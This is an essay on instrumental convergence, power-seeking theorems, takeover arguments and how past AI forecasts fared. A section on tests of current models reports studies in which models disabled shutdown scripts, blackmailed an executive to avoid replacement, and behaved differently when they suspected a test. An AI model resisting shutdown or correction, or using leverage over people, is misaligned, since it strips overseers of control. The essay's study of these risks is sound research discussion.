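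Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, preservation of one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

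Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. More computing power would let the program examine more positions, but never its off switch, which is not a chess position. This objection is right about chess programs, but it does not apply to agents that run commands on computers and send emails, because their options already include acting on the wider world.

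A more general problem is that Bostrom moves from what would be useful to what agents would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- *Goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

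Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

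Both philosophers are right that predicting an agent will pursue what is useful to it requires assumptions about what else it wants. A machine with a single goal would have no scruples to hold it back, but a forecaster who assumes a single goal is already assuming something about what the machine wants. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, sees an earlier gap in Bostrom's argument, which first needs an account of what it is for an act to promote a goal.

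### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues looked for a mathematical proof that agents tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

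where V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted optimally, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the agent gives to the future. E is an average over the rewards that the states might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

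Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with four other states, and will then stay for ever in the state it likes best. Five different rewards can be assigned to these five states in 120 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 24 of them. In the other 96, a far-sighted agent prefers to keep running. The theorem generalises this to cases where one act's options include a copy of another's, and no third act leads to any of them. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards then favour the act with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of others.

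Thorstad accepts the theorem's mathematics but has three objections to how people use it. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. The theorem may help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already pursuing a terrible goal, but it does not show that an AI would pursue such a goal.

His next objection replaces the shutdown state with an imaginary network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 45 states and the room still has four, the same counting favours Dreamland in 45 cases out of 49. But a sophisticated agent would probably regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. If so, designers can't rely on Dreamland to make AI safe, and the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, including whether they prefer to avoid shutdown.

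Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts possible reward functions and ignores how an agent comes to have one. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible reward functions that favour crime, but does not make him more dangerous.

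This last objection is the strongest. A count of reward functions gives a probability only if training picks among them more or less at random, and AI companies try hard to prevent this. Whether they succeed depends on their training methods, which theorems of this kind don't address. Thorstad's own evidence on whether they succeed is thin. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

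### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, the randomness that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Nobody has reason to expect her to prefer one way the world might go over another, and knowing how much she likes one possibility doesn't help predict how much she likes the rest. In a single choice between two acts, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

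Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices. One, which depends on a further assumption about the distribution of her desires, is towards acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Another bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get one particular prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three.

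The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia sees ten prizes on ten successive days and can take only one, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so nine times out of ten she waits. This bias can favour risking death, even though it looks like a drive to stay alive. In Gallow's example, it favours playing Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, because surviving a round leads to the same choice again.

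He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, argues that instrumental rationality does not even require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can choose either to act or to do nothing, and doing nothing has much the same effect as being dead.

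Gallow and Tarsney reach different results about survival largely because they make different assumptions about what agents can care about. Gallow's agent, Sia, may have preferences about her own acts, so she might want to calculate digits of pi without interruption, even to protect herself. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. If real AI systems care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, Gallow's model fits them better.

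Tarsney also proves that positions often cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dreads one prefers the first position, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot say which position it would prefer.

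This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome would help with almost any goal. Where many agents compete and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that one can derive the direction of an agent's incentives without assuming random goals. But the paper concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". At best, instrumental convergence identifies behaviours that developers should test for. It is not specific enough to give a date, a method or a probability.

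### Tests on current models

Two studies from 2025 looked for such behaviours. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut down the computer. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script to finish the task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The highest rate was 97% of runs.

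This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off only because it has games to win. But how often the models resisted depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models could not tell whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that those models were confused by their instructions, though that is not very reassuring if confusion is enough to make an agent disable its off switch.

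Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested sixteen models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model that managed a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

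Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which is a good reason not to rely on Thorstad's conversation about cancer. But the scenario was artificial, because the researchers put the compromising information in plain view and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

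Neither study directly tests instrumental convergence, which concerns agents with very different goals. These models had learned from much the same human writing, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so their similar behaviour may have a common source. Developers have since replaced all of them, and their successors may behave better or worse. The studies do show that a system can resist shutdown or replacement without anyone intending it to, and that small changes in its situation can make such resistance common or rare.

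### Physical and computational limits

Physical limits apply whatever an agent wants. Nielsen's examples, such as the speed of light, rule out certain inventions, and other limits can quantify what remains possible. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Suppose a machine tries to break a 256-bit encryption key by testing keys one by one, erasing at least one bit for each. Testing half of the keys would take more energy than the Sun gives off in ten billion trillion years.

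We can therefore safely predict that no superintelligence will break such a key this way at room temperature. But one could trick somebody into revealing the key or find a mistake in the software.

Limits are more useful for predicting growth. People use about 19 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 13 years. The economy could then keep growing at that pace only by collecting energy elsewhere or using it more efficiently. This prediction doesn't depend on what kind of minds run the economy, but we can't use it to work out whether people would still be part of it.

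Chaos limits how far ahead any mind can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold at every bounce. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the bumpers after twelve bounces, so nobody can predict the ball's path any further. Someone who measures the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict its path for about six bounces, and measuring ten thousand times more precisely adds only about six more.

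*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the broader conclusion that past a certain point, greater intelligence brings only limited benefit because the environment is too unpredictable. This may be true of long-range plans that cannot change once they are under way. But a pinball player does not need to know where the ball will be after twelve bounces, because she can watch it and move the flippers when it comes near. Similarly, a superintelligence that could not forecast the economy or the weather might still achieve its goals by reacting quickly and correcting its mistakes.

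### Competition and Hanson's emulated minds

Economists often predict what happens in a market without knowing what any buyer or seller ultimately wants. Robin Hanson applied their methods to a world of artificial minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that the first machines to match people would be software copies of particular human brains, called emulations or "ems", and used standard physics, economics and psychology to work out what would follow.

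Hanson's reasoning about wages is a good example. Suppose an em can do work for which people earn $50 an hour, and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour. Making another copy is profitable while the wage is above $1, so the copying continues until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. He also predicted that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, that the economy would double roughly every month, and that ordinary humans would live on their investments because they could no longer earn a living from work.

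These predictions are far more specific than those that follow from instrumental convergence, but they require more assumptions. Ems think like people, so Hanson could draw on existing knowledge of human behaviour. He was describing Vinge's weak superhumanity and largely left out the strong kind. He also assumed that many owners compete, that property rights hold, and that no government or cartel limits the number of copies. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that met his main assumptions and in at least 10% of all futures.

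AI developers have since made much more progress with machine learning than with copying brains, which removes most of the basis for his predictions about the habits and social life of ems. The reasoning about wages still applies, since a trained model is also cheap to copy, but it applies fully only if machines can replace workers completely. If a job still has a part that only people can do, cheap machines may make that part more valuable and raise the wages of those who do it.

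Hanson's method works best in a world with many competing agents, where Tarsney expects convergence to be least informative. If one agent can gain nearly absolute power, convergence becomes more informative and competition no longer constrains behavior. A forecaster therefore needs to know how concentrated power will be before choosing between the two methods.

### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide predictions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. They think it is relatively easy to predict that people will eventually build a technology that the laws of physics allow, and much harder to predict when. They consider the course of a conflict with a superintelligence a hard call, and do not expect real events to follow the book's story, in which an AI named Sable escapes and destroys humanity. But they consider the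 ending an easy call, and predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

This is the chess argument with humanity in the place of the club player. To supply the goal that the argument needs, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, without designing its goals, so it may end up with a goal that matched good behaviour only there. Almost any such goal, they continue, would be easier to achieve with the matter and energy that people need to live, and a superintelligence that competed with people for those resources would win.

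We can be confident in a conclusion that depends on three steps only if we are very confident in each step. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 73% chance. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, we would have to be more than 98% sure of each step on average.

Critics mostly dispute the argument's steps about goals. In his review of the book, William MacAskill accepted that training would probably leave AI systems imperfectly aligned with human wishes, but denied that an imperfectly aligned system would necessarily kill everybody. Thorstad similarly distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing it catastrophically. Gallow had already responded to Yudkowsky's earlier statement that everyone's death was "the obvious thing that would happen". He found only weak support for that outcome, even if an AI's desires were random, and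 he thinks progress will come from studying the desires AI systems actually have.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such studies could settle the matter in time. Researchers can examine only systems that are too weak to take over, and the first system strong enough to do so may behave differently because its situation is different. People would then get no second attempt. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that their argument relies on a sudden leap in capability, for which the book offers little support. If capability rises gradually, each generation of AI resembles the one before, and developers may discover dangerous goals while they can still correct them.

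The shutdown and blackmail experiments revealed unwanted behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm, as Collier would hope, but Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it suspected a test, which is the kind of gap that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. None of this makes human extinction easy to predict, but it does not make extinction improbable either, since a poor argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. Tarsney, who does not defend the whole case for catastrophe, says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

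## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

Reasoning about goals, physical limits and competition yields few dates, but forecasters have been naming dates since the 1950s. Many of those dates have now passed, so we can use the record to judge how much people can foresee. Some forecasters predicted what AI systems would be able to do, some predicted when, and some predicted how society would change as a result. A forecaster can be good at one of these kinds of prediction and bad at another.

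In 1993, Vinge believed that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for decades, he also gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without any machine that met his definition. The 2005–2030 window is still open at the end of 2026, but he attached no probability to it, so it will be hard to judge how wrong he was even in 2031.

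Vinge based his dates on the growth of computing power. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Hans Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another guessed that they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes around 2012 and the second around 2058, almost half a century later.

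Vinge's remarks about society were vaguer. In 1993 he wrote that people vastly underestimated the power and influence of the internet, and he was right. He also expected true technological unemployment as the singularity approached. That has not happened on a large scale, but he never said how much unemployment would count or how early it would appear.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains far more predictions, many of them for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for that year and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a success rate of 86%. People often repeat this figure, as Luu points out in *Futurist predictions*. They include Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The university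 charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, so both men had a stake in Kurzweil's reputation.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organised an independent grading of predictions from the same book. For his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group did the same through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. Their verdicts appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The last row of the table adds up to more than 100% because of rounding.

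| Grader and target year | True or nearly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's leniency about lateness explains little of his high score. He counted some predictions as essentially correct when he thought they would come true within a few years, arguing that the book made predictions for decades, not single years. Leaving out every prediction he rated essentially correct lowers his score only to 78%, which is still almost twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him.

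More of the gap comes from how he interpreted the wording. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people clipped music players to their sleeves. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He counted his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye as true because a few companies and army units had them. A volunteer who took "personal computer" to mean a laptop, and who expected ordinary shoppers to be able to buy such a display, would have marked all three false.

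The graders also split the text differently. Kurzweil found 147 predictions for 2009 and Armstrong found 172. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. This is false as a single prediction but half right as two, because local roads did stay conventional, which required no foresight to predict. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because a grader can count four mistakes instead of one when three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false.

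Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. The claim about his self-assessment is well supported, but whether he was an acceptable forecaster is harder to establish, because nobody knows what score an informed person would have got in 1999. Armstrong argued that even 30% is far better than chance, since the predictions were specific and most specific statements about the future are false. But some of Kurzweil's predictions were easy, and many were about the same trend in computer chips, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

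Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the five that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality, including one about a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The two that scored best were about society. One was that a human underclass would still be an issue, and the other was that people would protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. The underclass prediction did well because Kurzweil was predicting that something would stay the same. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

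Kurzweil regards the exponential curves in his books as perhaps his most important predictions, and he has a stronger case on those. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. His date of 2029 for human-level AI looked extreme in 1999 but is now close to what many forecasters expect. If it turns out to be roughly right, he will have correctly predicted the most important date in the book, even though he was wrong about most of daily life in 2019.

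### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala separated predictions of dates from other kinds, such as predictions of what would follow if people built a certain kind of AI. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and did not find this pattern.

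The comparison with failed predictions is weak because any collection of failures consists mostly of short-term forecasts. A 1970 forecast that AI was a century away, for example, cannot yet be counted as a failure. Also, if people always predict AI in twenty years, they will eventually be right. The study does show that, at least until 2012, experts' predicted dates were of very little use for knowing when human-level AI would arrive.

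*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for significant progress in a single summer. It finds that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

Surveys avoid the problem that only people with striking views publish predictions, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. It asked both groups to ignore whether anyone would actually use the machines. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

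An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap between them therefore shows how unsettled the researchers' opinions are. The date for tasks had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, and that change attracted the most attention, although it is much smaller than the gap. The answers also implied later dates when AI Impacts asked for the chance that something would happen within a given number of years than when it asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level.

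Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events and can revise their answers as often as they like, have moved further. In 2020 its forecasters thought the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By July 2026 they expected it in October 2032, and "weakly general" AI, a less demanding standard, in August 2028. The two dates differ partly because the harder question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. People should revise their forecasts when they learn something important, but a reader in 2020 would have been unwise to plan around a date that could move by almost forty years within six years.

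### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics) for the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the specialists said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, though the specialists did somewhat better.

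The institute's later panels may also be underestimating AI progress. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is doing so substantially. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey's definition is demanding because it requires AI to surpass nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates could therefore be right even if the experts are too pessimistic about benchmarks.

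Forecasters do not always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Participants expected AI to solve 88% of the programming problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. But they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned. Even one-year forecasts are only modestly accurate. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

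### AI 2027

The most detailed recent forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI automates its own development during 2027. The group says its method is to write a concrete story, wait, compare it with what happens, and then adjust the dates.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's first check of its forecasts, from February 2026, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.

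As with Kurzweil, the overall grade depends on the scoring rules. The group averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which it thought less informative than capability. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in one trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the trajectory it had published, which contained a mistake.

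In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the grade for AI 2027 to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from removing old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. In both checks, AI 2027 got the general direction right but predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up from AI, of only 15% to 30% this year, as Mowshowitz notes.

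The group's dates became later during 2025 and have since become earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland's median for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now expect one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

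Forecast dates can move a lot because they often depend on one or two poorly known numbers. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train AI that could transform the economy. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on the cost of computing and how much companies would spend. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to less than a fourfold improvement, while 200% a year compounds to about 240-fold. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

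AI 2027 looks much less accurate when compared with data on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says the scenario overestimates these task lengths more than a hundredfold, and that the gap is growing.

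This comparison is not quite fair to the scenario, because the scenario's task lengths refer to METR's benchmark. METR times skilled people who do not know the project, and an expert might need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for this still leaves a gap of more than a factor of ten. Naam's data and METR's are compatible if AI can help researchers a lot while failing at many of the tasks they give it, but they support different forecasts. If the long, messy tasks in Naam's data hold research back, Lifland's new date is probably too early.

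### Forecasts of what society will do

The scenario was less accurate about how people would react. It predicted that in mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and make a great effort to acquire computing power. In August the forecasters wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead has been two months at most. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they now suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

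Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), shows the same weakness. It predicted the course of AI so well that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a slightly garbled history of the following years, but it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda that did not come. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecast general AI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important, and much of the essay's argument about rivalry between countries depended on it.

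This pattern rests on only a few cases, but it has a plausible explanation. Improvements in AI come from many researchers pursuing similar goals, so individual successes and failures tend to average out. Whether a government merges its AI companies can depend on a few officials, who may also read the forecasts and try to stop them from coming true.

### Accuracy over decades

Most of these forecasts looked less than ten years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy searched for evidence about longer ones in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), and concluded that past exercises reveal very little. Many forecasters had written too vaguely for anyone to grade them, and few had given probabilities. It was usually impossible to compare their forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that a trend would continue, so nobody could tell whether a high score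 reflected skill or easy questions. Kurzweil has written down more predictions than most forecasters, but his have all these problems.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues graded probability forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

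Some expert knowledge can therefore remain useful for as long as 25 years. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately asked about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. For example, a country needs years to develop a nuclear weapon, and most countries never try. AI in 2026 is changing quickly, so the finding gives little reason to trust forecasts of AI for 2050.

### What the record shows about the time after superintelligence

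Suppose a forecaster has been right about AI 80% of the time. Her methods might keep working after superintelligence arrives, or they might fail then. We would expect the same record up to now in either case, so seeing it should not change how likely we think each one is.

The relevance of her record depends on why she was right. Her success depended on people continuing to do the research if she extended trends that human researchers produced, but not if she relied on physical limits. Her record also becomes more relevant if the transition is gradual, because each year in which AI does more of the research is a partial test of her methods. The first such test was not encouraging. The AI 2027 group had been roughly right about the pace of AI while people did most of the research, but gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR reported when AI began to do more of it. This is a single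 case, and METR may have overestimated the speed-up, but we would expect this kind of failure if forecasts become less reliable as machines take over the research.

A poor record shows that certain people, using certain methods, were too confident, but the event may still happen, and someone else might have predicted it correctly. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Kurzweil's prediction, made in the 1980s, was off by only about a year, so an observer in 1980 would have been wrong to conclude from Simon's failure that nobody could predict such things.

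Past failures don't justify confidence that superintelligence is far away. That is also a forecast, and cautious forecasters have a poor record too, as shown by the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave for the mathematics medal. Since both hopeful and sceptical forecasters have made large errors, the sensible response is to give wider ranges of dates, including some that seem uncomfortably early and others that seem absurdly late.

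## Whether planning requires prediction

Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2028 or in 2060 still has to decide what to do this year. A sceptic may say that nothing after its arrival should affect the decision. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, came close to saying so. He wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which "makes long-term thinking an impractical thing in a Singularity future". The full argument has three steps:

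1. A plan is useful only if we can predict what our acts will cause.
2. We cannot predict what our acts will cause after superintelligence arrives.
3. Planning for that period is therefore useless.

Vinge wrote that the singularity might not happen, and that planning more than fifty years ahead could then be very important. Suppose a plan costs $1 and returns $20 if there is no singularity, but nothing if there is one. Even someone who is 90% sure of a singularity should adopt the plan, because it returns $2 on average. But this is a reason to plan for futures without a singularity, and it doesn't refute the sceptic's conclusion about the singularity itself.

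### How expecting a singularity changes behaviour

Accepting the sceptic's argument may change how people act, even if the argument is unsound. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, observed in *The Singularity* (1999) that the prospect of a singularity changes behaviour. When he was writing, during the dot-com boom, people were already talking about the near future in months instead of years, and about the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. They treated whatever lay beyond the imagined singularity as unknowable, not just unknown. They came to see haste as a virtue and described what they might once have called recklessness as "swift and decisive action".

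The effect Brand described is plausible, though he gave no data and people in a boom have other reasons to hurry. Managers who must choose between launching a product now and testing it for six months can easily estimate what the delay would cost. If they believe nobody can know anything about the harm the product might do in ten years, they will probably leave that harm out of the comparison, which amounts to assuming it is zero. Brand was also uncertain about the singularity, but he wanted people to warn about it early and begin to build in correctives.

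The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling mocked the passivity of some believers in the singularity in his 2004 talk, *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he described them as seeing no point in motivating voters or raising money because they believed a smooth line on a graph guaranteed that they would soon be superhuman.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued that because AI's effects are unpredictable, people shouldn't worry too much about it. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he wrote that almost everyone alive in America had been spared truly radical technological change, and that AI would end this. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (The Free Press), he argued that nobody had foreseen the final effects of fire or the printing press, but that people had been right to go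 ahead with fire. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from "no one can predict" to "it'll be fine". Alexander is right that the second claim does not follow from the first. Some disaster can also be likely even if each specific disaster is unlikely. For example, if a hundred possible disasters each have a 0.5% chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 50%.

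### Which predictions a plan needs

The word "predict" in the sceptic's argument can mean to *forecast* which future will happen, or to make a *conditional prediction* about what an act would do if a certain future happened. Engineers who build a bridge in an earthquake zone cannot forecast the next large earthquake, but they can predict that the bridge will stand if the ground shakes with a certain force. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* gives a similar example, in which engineers can warn that a nuclear plant's design might cause a meltdown even if nobody can say what nuclear power will do to society in the long run.

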